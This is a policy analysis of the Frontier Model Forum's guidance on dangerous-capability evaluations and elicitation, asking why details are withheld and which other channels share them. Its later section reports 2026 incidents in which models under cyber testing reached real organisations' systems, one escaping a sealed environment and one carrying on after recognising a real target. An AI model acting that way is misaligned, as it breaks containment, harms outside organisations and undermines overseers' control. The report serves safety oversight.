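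The Forum's trusted tier also allows developers to share details with governments and outside researchers, so the two approaches overlap. But under STREAM, a developer that withholds elicitation details must have someone independent review them, while the Forum recommends withholding them by default and asks for no such check. STREAM's approach is better for public trust, but it depends on finding a third party that is competent and truly independent. A developer could also meet every STREAM criterion while reporting a bad test, because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting.

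### Comparing dangerous details with harmless ones

The table compares how a piece of information could help an attacker with what the Forum's guidance provides. The hazard judgements in the second column are approximate.

| Information | Could it help an attacker? | What the Forum's guidance provides | Does hazard explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous biology | Yes | No full question sets | Yes |
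| Scaffolding tuned for biology | Possibly | General techniques | Partly |
| Number of participants in a trial | No | Advice to use large enough samples | No |
| Human baseline | No | Matters to consider | No |
| Computing budget for research-engineering tasks | Very little | No figure or method | No |
| Pass mark for research-engineering tasks | No | None | No |

A sample size contains no biology. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs about

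*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people in each group. If 10 per cent of novices succeed without a model, detecting a rise to 20 per cent takes about 196 people per group. The formula works equally well for laboratory work and for baking, and the Forum could have included it in any of its documents.

Other researchers have published much more about a real trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work in the summer of 2025, with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The team preregistered the trial and published the criteria for success and the tools each group could use. It also reported that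 the low completion rates limited the study's statistical power, a useful warning for anyone planning a smaller trial.

The Forum may have helped to fund this study. In June 2025 it said it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The design was very similar, with novices attempting a multi-step procedure using either AI or only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide whether and when to release them. If this is the same trial, the board allowed publication of far more about the method than the March brief recommends for uplift studies. Otherwise, the researchers still judged those details safe to publish.

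Human baselines are a similar case. The March brief says that publishing human performance probably wouldn't increase the risks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a biology benchmark for AI agents, lists precisely specified human baselines among its design principles, along with minimizing information hazards. Yet the April 2025 report leaves the choice of baseline to the developer, even for harmless subjects.

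The strongest evidence for the hazard explanation is the difference between biology and cybersecurity. The Forum's cyber report names nine public benchmarks, while its biosafety thresholds brief names none. Details of cyber tests can also help attackers, but software companies can often fix a flaw once they know about it. Protecting people from a pathogen takes longer, so more caution about biology is reasonable.

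However, naming a benchmark doesn't reveal its questions. The Forum had named LAB-Bench and WMDP, which both test biology, in its April 2025 report, three weeks before it published the thresholds brief. It described the virology test on its website a month after the brief. Concern about hazardous information can't be the reason the brief lacks benchmark names.

A more recent brief on biology has the same mixture of justified and unexplained gaps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says evaluators need to examine whether AI agents can use specialised biological software and carry out long sequences of work without help, and it calls for tests of agents and tools in combination. It doesn't include a detailed list of tasks, which makes sense because such a list might be dangerous. But it also doesn't say how many attempts to allow, how to choose a human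 comparison or what to record, and that guidance would be much the same for a harmless task such as chemistry homework. The brief cites a published assessment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, of whether agents can select and use biological tools, so some work on the subject is safe enough to publish.

The hazard explanation is least convincing for autonomous AI research, because describing research-engineering tasks is harmless. Publishing better ways to get models to do AI research could arguably speed up the development of more dangerous models, but the Forum doesn't make that argument in its briefs on disclosure.

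The case for caution is stronger for general elicitation methods. Scaffolding that helps a model find mistakes in a harmless experiment might also help it with a dangerous one, so a method can be hazardous even if it was developed on a harmless test. This could justify withholding detailed instructions that work across many subjects, but not leaving out a rule for combining repeated attempts or a request to report the token budget, since neither makes a model more capable.

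Even in biology, the Frontier Model Forum gives "proprietary concerns", as well as misuse and attention hazards, as reasons to keep details of training data private. It also puts developers' custom benchmarks in the trusted tier, along with datasets that contain dangerous knowledge. Under this guidance, a company could therefore withhold a test because it is dangerous or because it is valuable, and readers of its public report might not be able to tell which.

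## Do competitive secrecy and the way the guidance is drafted explain it?

Competitive secrecy explains why the Forum's guidance has no detailed recipes for elicitation, because a method that brings out a dangerous skill usually improves a product as well, but it explains little else. The guidance probably lacks pass marks more because the science is unsettled and it is difficult to write one text for six firms. Worries about legal liability could account for the permissive wording.

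### Why an elicitation method can be a trade secret

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Many elicitation methods could qualify. Suppose testers find that a model succeeds in breaking into a practice network twice as often with scaffolding that makes it write a plan, keep notes and check its work. The same scaffolding would help the firm's coding assistant finish longer jobs for customers. A competitor who read a full description could copy it without paying for the experiments, and the firm could never make it secret again.

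The Frontier Model Forum tells testers to work closely with post-training teams, which also do much of the work that makes a model useful to customers. These teams improve the product with largely the same training data, prompts, tools and extra computing time that reveal a dangerous skill.

The April 2025 report also lists "compute multipliers" among the factors for deciding which planned models need testing. A compute multiplier is an improvement in a model's design or training that gives the same performance with less computation. With a multiplier of 3, a developer that spends $100 million on computing can match a rival that spends $300 million without it. Elicitation can be worth even more, according to research that AISI cited in its protocol. The same list includes launch plans and expected computing needs, so a firm that publicly explained why it chose a model for assessment might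 have to mention those too.

However, testers don't need a firm's best secret techniques for most assessments. The Forum's standard is what a realistic adversary could do, and a low-skilled criminal mostly relies on public techniques. In April 2025 the Forum listed systematic prompting, scaffolding tools and longer reasoning as techniques available outside the companies. It could have described how to apply these thoroughly without revealing much. Secret techniques matter more when the threat is a government that has stolen a model's weights and employs skilled engineers, or when a developer wants to anticipate what outsiders will discover later.

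For the research-engineering suite described earlier, the April report leaves open nine of the ten choices an evaluator must make. Firms could plausibly treat three of them as trade secrets: the extra training, the prompts and the tools. A firm would lose almost nothing by recommending a number of attempts, a human baseline or a list of settings to report. The computing budget is a less clear case because it hints at costs, but AISI has published budgets and prices for its own tests. A pass mark and a safety margin show how much risk a firm will tolerate but reveal little about how it builds models.

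### Researchers on withholding safety work

People who have worked at these companies say that some safety research stays internal, but they disagree about how much and why. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, collects several of their accounts. It calls holding back important safety research for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". The writer was confident that companies keep some work internal, but much less confident about their motives.

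The post suggests several ways a company could benefit from keeping its safety methods secret. Corporate customers value reliability, so a company might want to be the only one that can prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A company with better safety methods would have a head start if governments tightened their rules. A company might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, to avoid criticism for not using it.

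Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its work on existential risk, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had faced pushback on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. An Anthropic researcher said staff there are generally very free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

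None of these accounts is specifically about elicitation, and the pushback Adler describes sounds more like fear of bad publicity than fear of competitors. The best evidence of a competitive motive concerns Google DeepMind. According to the post, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. The embargo could easily cover a paper on elicitation, although it isn't specific to safety research.

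The post also cites a study of driverless cars by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), who found that companies kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a driverless car company must demonstrate safety before it can deploy its cars, so safety knowledge helps it get to market. AI developers can usually release a model without showing that they test it better than others do.

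In response to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a commenter objected that customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but have little reason to pay extra for a supplier less likely to contribute to a global catastrophe, since that risk falls on everyone. If this is right, a firm gains little by hiding a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons. It still has a reason to hide the scaffolding it used in the test, because customers will pay for what the scaffolding does. Another commenter thought companies probably wouldn't want to publish by default their methods for scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people can't easily check), because these methods also make models more capable.

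The post recommended supporting the Forum as a trusted intermediary between companies. One reader replied that some industry groups are an easy way to get good publicity while others are powerful and independent, and that a group's existence on paper shows very little. The writer conceded the point, having relied mostly on the Forum's own descriptions, but still thought a private channel could help, because a company's lawyers might let competitors see research that they wouldn't release to the public.

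A private channel could work well for embarrassing or hazardous findings, because it keeps them from journalists and criminals. It works much less well for trade secrets, because the other members are the competitors a firm most wants to keep them from.

### Distillation as a test case

The members seem more willing to share information when keeping it secret benefits an outsider, as with adversarial distillation. A distiller could, for example, send a chatbot a million hard mathematics problems and train its own model on the chatbot's worked answers, which may cost far less than reaching the same level independently.

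The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026) describes several ways to distill a model. Many of them target the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Companies usually hide the full chain of thought, so distillers ask the model to show its working, correct a draft of someone else's reasoning, or grade an answer and explain the grade. Distillers can also train a second program to tell the copy's answers from the original's, then adjust the copy until the program can't tell them apart.

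The Forum points out that people also use all these methods for harmless purposes, so a company that watches only its own traffic may miss a distiller. If six firms each investigate only customers who send more than 200,000 such requests, a distiller could send 100,000 to each firm, 600,000 in total, without being investigated.

The Hindustan Times article on how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Forum appears to rest on Bloomberg's reporting. The same account appeared in April 2026 in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) and, at greater length, in The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). The Forum declined to comment, so OpenAI's confirmation is the only statement on the record.

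#### Who loses from silence

A simple model shows why firms might share signs of distillation but keep elicitation methods to themselves. Suppose each of the six members has an elicitation technique that wins it 10 units of profit, taken equally from the other five. Each gains 10 and loses 2 to each rival, so they all break even, as they would if they pooled their techniques. If one firm had a better technique that won it 15 units, it would net 5 units and lose that gain by pooling, so the firm with the best technique would have the least reason to share.

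Distillation takes profit from all six firms and gives it to outsiders. If distillers cost each firm 10 units of profit, and shared warnings cut that loss to 4 but required staff time worth 1, each firm would be 5 units better off. The warnings also reveal little to competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists information that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks companies could usefully share. The list includes account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are coded fingerprints of users' requests. None of these shows how a company builds or tests its models.

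The model leaves out the shared benefit of better safety tests. If one member's poor testing led to a disaster, governments might restrict all six, so even the leading firm has some reason to help the others. But that benefit is uncertain and may be years away, while a rival could put a good technique into its product within months.

The reports fit this reasoning. According to Just Security, the three companies named in the Bloomberg account had each publicly disclosed information about distillation earlier in 2026. The jailbreaks members have exchanged are similar, since an attacker may be able to use the same one on several firms' models. The Forum hasn't named an elicitation method among the things its members have shared. These are only a few examples, and the members may have shared what most clearly fitted the agreement's categories.

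#### Security and profit

The Forum has serious security reasons for worrying about distillation, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. In the February brief, the Forum warned that a distilled coding model may keep strong abilities, which could help with cyberattacks, while learning little of the original's safety training. If the distiller then releases the copy as an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, no company can monitor its users or close their accounts. Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation.

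Copying also leaves defenders less time to prepare. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones on cyber abilities in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, according to Just Security. Distillation may have caused some of this narrowing, though open-weight developers also improve their models in other ways.

The companies' financial interest is just as clear. The Star, citing an anonymous source, reports that US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI complained to Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. The Forum's brief doesn't mention lost sales, but the abilities it lists as common targets, such as general reasoning and coding, are among the most valuable to paying customers.

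Outsiders have questioned the companies' position. LawAI, a research institute, disputes the common assumption that distillation is theft. Axios observes in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that companies with closed models stand to benefit if policymakers examine open-weight models more closely.

Security and profit both give the companies a reason to cooperate here, so this case can't show which mattered more. The exchange that attracted the most press coverage also protects members' revenue, which makes it harder to argue that they share only out of concern for the public.

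The cooperation seems to have been narrow even with billions at stake, since Meserole testified two months after the Bloomberg report that members hadn't discussed countermeasures. Just Security reports that employees at leading developers often privately cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not working together more. The article says competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its authors have an interest in the legal explanation, since they advised on a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect cooperation on AI security risks from antitrust claims.

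Distillation also gives companies a new reason to keep elicitation methods secret, because instructions for getting a model's best work could help a distiller collect better training data from it.

### Writing one text for six firms

A document that speaks for several companies tends to include only what all of them will accept. Suppose the Forum drafts ten specific recommendations, and each of its six members independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each one. If all six must agree, a recommendation's chance of being included is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent, so on average two or three of the ten would remain. If four votes were enough, about nine would. The Forum hasn't said how it settles disagreements, and real firms don't decide independently, but a unanimity rule could make a document vague even if nobody had anything to hide.

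The evidence for this is fairly good, since the members differ in their thresholds, baselines and benchmarks. In its brief on reporting biological tests, the Forum said it lacked the consensus to recommend publishing elicitation techniques. Where the members' frameworks already agreed, as on the core threshold for biological weapons, the Forum was able to publish a shared position.

Firms can also agree on numbers, as they did in the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which came a few months after Anthropic's own scoring system. Six firms may find it easier to amend one firm's draft than to write a scale together from scratch. No member has published a comparable draft on elicitation, perhaps because it would have to reveal its own methods first.

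Disagreement can't explain every gap, though. Firms that use 5, 10 and 50 attempts can recommend that everyone report their number without agreeing on one. The Forum could have listed settings to disclose without asking any member to change how it tests.

#### Comparing the members' own system cards

System cards can help show whether secrecy or the need for consensus made the Forum's guidance vague. A company doesn't need five competitors to approve its own system card, so the cards should be more specific than the guidance if consensus was the cause. If the companies were protecting trade secrets, the cards should be about as vague as the guidance, because a company loses a secret whichever document reveals it.

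The cards are more specific about which tests a company ran. The Frontier Model Forum refers readers to OpenAI's card for Deep Research, which compares a model with medical professionals on virology troubleshooting, and to Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which uses several levels of human expertise as benchmarks for questions about biological weapons. The cards tend to give less detail about method, since McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports often leave out basic details.

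Drafting by consensus therefore probably explains why the Forum doesn't recommend particular tests and comparison groups. But firms writing alone also give little detail about elicitation, so that omission must have another cause. Trade secrecy is one candidate, but a company might also leave out its elicitation methods because publishing them would be hazardous or because nobody had time to write them up. OpenAI described the settings that raised its score on a puzzle benchmark, which shows that a firm will publish such details when they make its product look better.

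### An unsettled science and a small budget

Some of the guidance is vague because nobody knows the answer. For example, researchers have no agreed method for turning the results of a threat simulation into an estimate of real risk. The Frontier Model Forum mentions structured surveys of experts and forecasters as one approach, but these would produce informed opinions rather than a measurement.

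Pass marks have the same problem. The Forum suggests using threat simulations to calibrate the simpler tests, by finding out which scores correspond to real help for an attacker. That would take many expensive simulations. The laboratory trial described earlier had only nine successes, too few to calibrate a pass mark. A pass mark could also go out of date quickly, as Meserole acknowledged when he said that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation.

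But parts of the science are settled. Machine learning researchers have long kept the data they use for adjustments separate from the final test data, and statisticians have standard formulas for sample sizes. The April report recommends checking that test data hasn't leaked into the training data and using "sufficient sample sizes", but it doesn't recommend setting aside separate tasks for adjustments or explain how to calculate a sample size. Organizations can also give provisional advice where the science is unsettled, as METR did when it published detailed guidelines and called them informed guesses.

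If immature science were the main reason the guidance is vague, the Frontier Model Forum should have made it more precise as the evidence improved. AISI's experiments on computing budgets gave the Forum new material in 2026, but its publications list for September that year had no new report on capability assessment or elicitation.

The list also suggests that the Forum has limited capacity. It published four technical reports between 22 April and 4 August 2025, but only one in the following 13 months. It continued to publish briefs on subjects such as the security of AI agents and whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought. A staff paid from about $3 million a year can't keep revising guidance on every subject, and its members' engineers have to take time from their own work to contribute.

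Money would limit original experiments less than it might seem. At the average price AISI gave for a 50-million-token attempt, five attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost roughly $1,000 per model. Designing and checking the tasks would cost far more because of the staff time involved, but the Forum could pay outsiders to do it. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. A rule for combining repeated attempts would need no experiment and could be added to the 26-page report in a few sentences.

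### When advice becomes a legal duty

Companies may also fear that voluntary advice will be used as evidence against them. Suppose the Forum had told developers to test cyber abilities with at least 50 million tokens per attempt, and a member had stopped at 2 million. If criminals then used its model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could argue that the company had ignored the industry's standard of care. Their argument would be much weaker if the guidance said only that developers may consider larger token budgets.

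Vague guidance gives companies only partial protection from liability, because US courts don't let an industry define reasonable care for itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but the court said that a whole industry could lag behind what care requires. A company that followed a precise standard can also offer that as evidence of care in its defense. Lawyers may still prefer loose wording, because a company can more easily foresee falling short of a precise standard than being helped by one in a lawsuit.

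Liability explains the guidance's use of "may" better than secrecy does. A company that agrees developers should preregister their tests reveals none of its methods, but it takes on a commitment that someone could hold it to. The multilingual brief of July 2026 counts against this explanation, because in it the Forum gave firm instructions on what to report. The Forum also doesn't avoid formal standards altogether, since it commented on a draft testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in September 2025. However, a company that expects a standard to bind it has good reason to help write it.

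The Frontier Model Forum hasn't said that liability affected its guidance on capability assessment. The nearest evidence is its May 2026 brief advising governments on rules for reporting incidents. The brief asked for definitions tied to concrete thresholds and developed with help from the companies that would have to report. It warned that organisations would interpret vague criteria differently, "undermining comparability and eroding confidence in the data". The same criticism applies to the Forum's own advice on capability tests. The Forum has a good argument for precise reporting rules, because regulators need reports they can compare. But a company that wanted to limit its legal exposure would also ask for precision in rules that bind it and flexibility in advice that might be used against it.

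## What stays unshared, and which other channels carry it?

The guidance is general and omits five kinds of information that an evaluator would want: elicitation procedures, computing budgets, failed tests, results on unreleased models, and pass marks. The members may share some of this with each other privately, but outsiders cannot confirm that from the published documents.

### Absent, or only undocumented?

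| Information | Forum's public guidance | Members' private exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation procedures detailed enough to repeat | Known to be absent | Undocumented, apart from jailbreaks |
| Computing budgets for tests | Known to be absent | Undocumented |
| Failed tests | Known to be absent | Undocumented |
| Results on unreleased models | Known to be absent | Undocumented |
| Pass marks | Known to be absent, apart from the suggestion to use expert performance for weapons | Undocumented |

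"Undocumented" means that nothing public shows members exchanging this information, though they may have done so. Members can send each other working jailbreaks as well as written descriptions, because the Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that they may share "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks.

Failed tests include faulty test set-ups and elicitation techniques that made no difference. Suppose six developers each try the same 20 techniques, spending two weeks on each, and 15 don't help. If one developer had gone first and told the others which techniques failed, each of the other five would have saved 30 weeks. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a technique that fails on one model may work on another.

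Outside researchers have the least information. They have system cards, which often omit basic details of method, and what organisations such as AISI and METR publish. Developers outside the Forum read the same documents but need the missing details more urgently, because they have to test their own models. A company a year behind the leaders may soon build a model with abilities that Forum members have already tested for, and it would have to work out for itself which tools and how many tokens the test needs.

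Governments get some of this information through testing agreements and, in the European Union, through the AI Act. Even the Forum's members may not know each other's methods, in which case they can compare their results only with what their rivals publish.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 shows how companies can learn of each other's failed tests. During cybersecurity evaluations, models from four Forum members (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got into the systems of real organisations unconnected to the tests.

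OpenAI's case, in which its models escaped a sealed test environment on their own, became public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models included "an even more capable pre-release model" and that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders.

The other three companies' cases had a simpler cause. Their models were in test environments that should have had no internet access but did. All three companies were using Irregular, the testing firm that had worked with AISI on token budgets. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. Irregular described Google's case as the "same issue"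 others had already reported, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* also connects Irregular with incidents at OpenAI, while TechRadar names only Anthropic and Meta.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents |
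| May | Google's model gets into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its test records and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular notifies "all relevant labs", including Google |
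| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms the May incidents |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation. The fault had gone unnoticed for about three months, although the transcripts recorded it.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its case within days of Irregular's warning. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google waited about seven weeks and spoke publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. Google had told the three companies and federal authorities. It argued that the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped when it discovered the mistake. It compared the episode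 to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Others in the industry rejected the comparison and called the intrusions a serious failure of containment.

### Would the agreement cover such failures?

The agreement's three categories cover flaws in models, attacks on models, and models' dangerous abilities. The fault at Irregular was in the test environment, not in a model, and nobody was attacking the models.

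The category of capabilities of concern fits better, because the Forum's examples include offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. OpenAI's case clearly belongs in it, since its models escaped a sealed environment by themselves. Anthropic's case is more doubtful, because the company said its models had used only basic techniques and judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

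Other developers would want to know how Anthropic's models reacted. The oldest of the three, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same thing but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic cautioned that three accidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, these reactions are evidence about autonomy, and the Forum requires only that shared information "relate to" a category.

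The rules would also let a recipient make good use of such a warning, since the nine permitted uses include preparing for incidents, improving tests and looking for weaknesses in one's own systems. It is less clear that a member could send the warning under the agreement if the only news was that a supplier had left a connection open. Members could still have told each other outside the agreement, and a supplier's configuration error is hardly a sensitive subject under antitrust law.

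Two months before the first disclosure, the Frontier Model Forum recommended voluntary channels for near misses and other less serious events, which favours using the Forum's own channel for these cases. Google evidently thought its case was one of these less serious events.

### Did the members warn each other?

There is no public evidence that any warning passed through the Forum. The known warnings came through OpenAI's public disclosure and through Irregular. Anthropic said it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It would probably have started sooner if OpenAI had privately warned the other members before then. Google said it heard about its own case from Irregular. Anthropic believed Irregular hadn't known about the fault before Anthropic found it, so Irregular could hardly have warned anyone before 27 July. It had told its other clients by the end of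 the month.

Anthropic's post names several organisations that the company had contacted, including Irregular and METR, but not the Frontier Model Forum or another developer. It also encourages other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic might have included this even if it had already told the other Forum members, because many developers don't belong to the Forum. The Forum's publications list of 10 September had no title about the incidents.

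This is weak evidence that the members didn't use the channel, because its contents are confidential and a company that had warned its rivals might not mention it. But the public record shows that a public post and a shared supplier were enough to spread the news within about a week.

No channel could have spread the news before July, because nobody had noticed the fault. Sharing would help most if several companies were looking for faults and each told the others at once. Suppose three developers use the same faulty environment, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing the fault each month. A developer working alone would take five months on average to notice it. The chance that at least one of the three notices in a given month is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, so with immediate sharing all three would know after about two months on average. These figures are invented,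 but sharing would help companies learn of faults sooner whenever they have a supplier in common.

The incidents also led Anthropic to publish details that other evaluators could act on and that companies seldom give when a test goes as planned. It disclosed that the models had kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public version. The prompt told them they had no internet access and didn't limit where they could search. Anthropic thought a prompt defining the limits of the exercise would probably have prevented the problem.

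Anthropic didn't discuss whether the fault had affected any published scores. The fault could have affected them, since the Forum warned in its April 2025 report that internet access changes results.

### Who else sees this information?

Several other channels carry some of the information that the Forum's channels don't. They differ in whether a developer has to explain how it elicited its model's capabilities and in who reads the explanation.

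| Channel | Does it demand detail on elicitation? | Who sees the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by government institutes | No, the institutes do their own elicitation | The institute and the developer, then anyone who reads what they publish |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of 2025 | No | Both companies, then the public |
| The Forum's advice on third-party assessments | No | Whoever the developer and the assessor agree on |
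| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the contract | The evaluators, and the public after redactions |
| EU code of practice | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| California law | No | The public for summaries, state officials for incidents |
| New York law, from 2027 | No | Much the same as in California |

#### Government testing

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in 2025. According to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), many developers now have similar voluntary channels with the US government. Its footnotes cite a May 2026 Guardian report on a further deal for the government to review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The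 UK's AI Security Institute has similar access to several companies' models.

Government testers usually build their own harness and choose their own budget, so a developer doesn't have to hand over its methods. Their tests give the government, and sometimes the public, an independent estimate of what a model can do. When the US and UK institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they published descriptions of their tasks and the tools they gave the models. AISI has since published the token budgets for much of its cyber testing.

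Outside testers may miss a setting that the developer's own staff know about, as with ARC-AGI-3. If a government had both its own score and the developer's, with the set-up behind each, it could see how much capability its testers had failed to elicit. The voluntary agreements are not known to require developers to share their scores and set-ups.

#### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

On 27 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run. The models were already on sale, which avoided the antitrust problem of revealing a rival's next product.

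The exercise shows that two competitors can examine each other's models without a government or the Forum arranging it. But it dealt mostly with how models tend to behave, such as whether they flatter users, invent facts, give in to jailbreaks or scheme against their developers, and didn't assess the most a model could do to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Each company ran its existing tests on the other's models, which it knew less well than its own, and neither presented the results as an exact comparison. Readers learned what the tests covered and how the models scored, but not how either company elicits dangerous capabilities.

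#### Third-party assessments and embedded evaluators

The Forum's August 2025 report, *Third-Party Assessments*, is part of its series on putting safety frameworks into practice. Like the rest of the series, it is advice, so a member can follow it without showing an assessor its elicitation methods.

The Forum's report also left open how much access an assessor should have inside a company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) states that there are "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. OpenAI made much the same point in November. Both companies were members of the Forum when it published its report.

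Embedded evaluators are staff of an outside organisation who work inside a developer with something like an employee's access. Amodei promised such evaluators in his 12 September essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

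On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work on these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. They can presumably read records of how Anthropic elicits its models' capabilities and what budgets it uses. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content.

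SecureBio comes closer to assessing capabilities, because it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But it has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can see some of the material that the company's own researchers use, including versions of a model saved during training, source code and evaluation data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could easily include elicitation details, but none of the four has the job of checking tests for biological or cyber capabilities:

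- METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its work.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training.
- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for six people on whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. They will examine whether evaluations can elicit such behaviour, which is a question about elicitation, though not about dangerous skills.
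- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Critics argue that this is much less than Altman promised. Assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors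 and the investigations but concluded that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't see.

The companies had wanted more control over publication. A Reuters article carried by NDTV reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. Elicitation methods are a clear example of such information.

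METR now has people inside both companies, so it may be able to compare how the two rivals test their models. It presumably can't tell either one what the other does. But it could publish a general finding that no single company's report could provide, for example that both had stopped their tests while scores were still rising.

#### Duties in the European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest on elicitation. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way.

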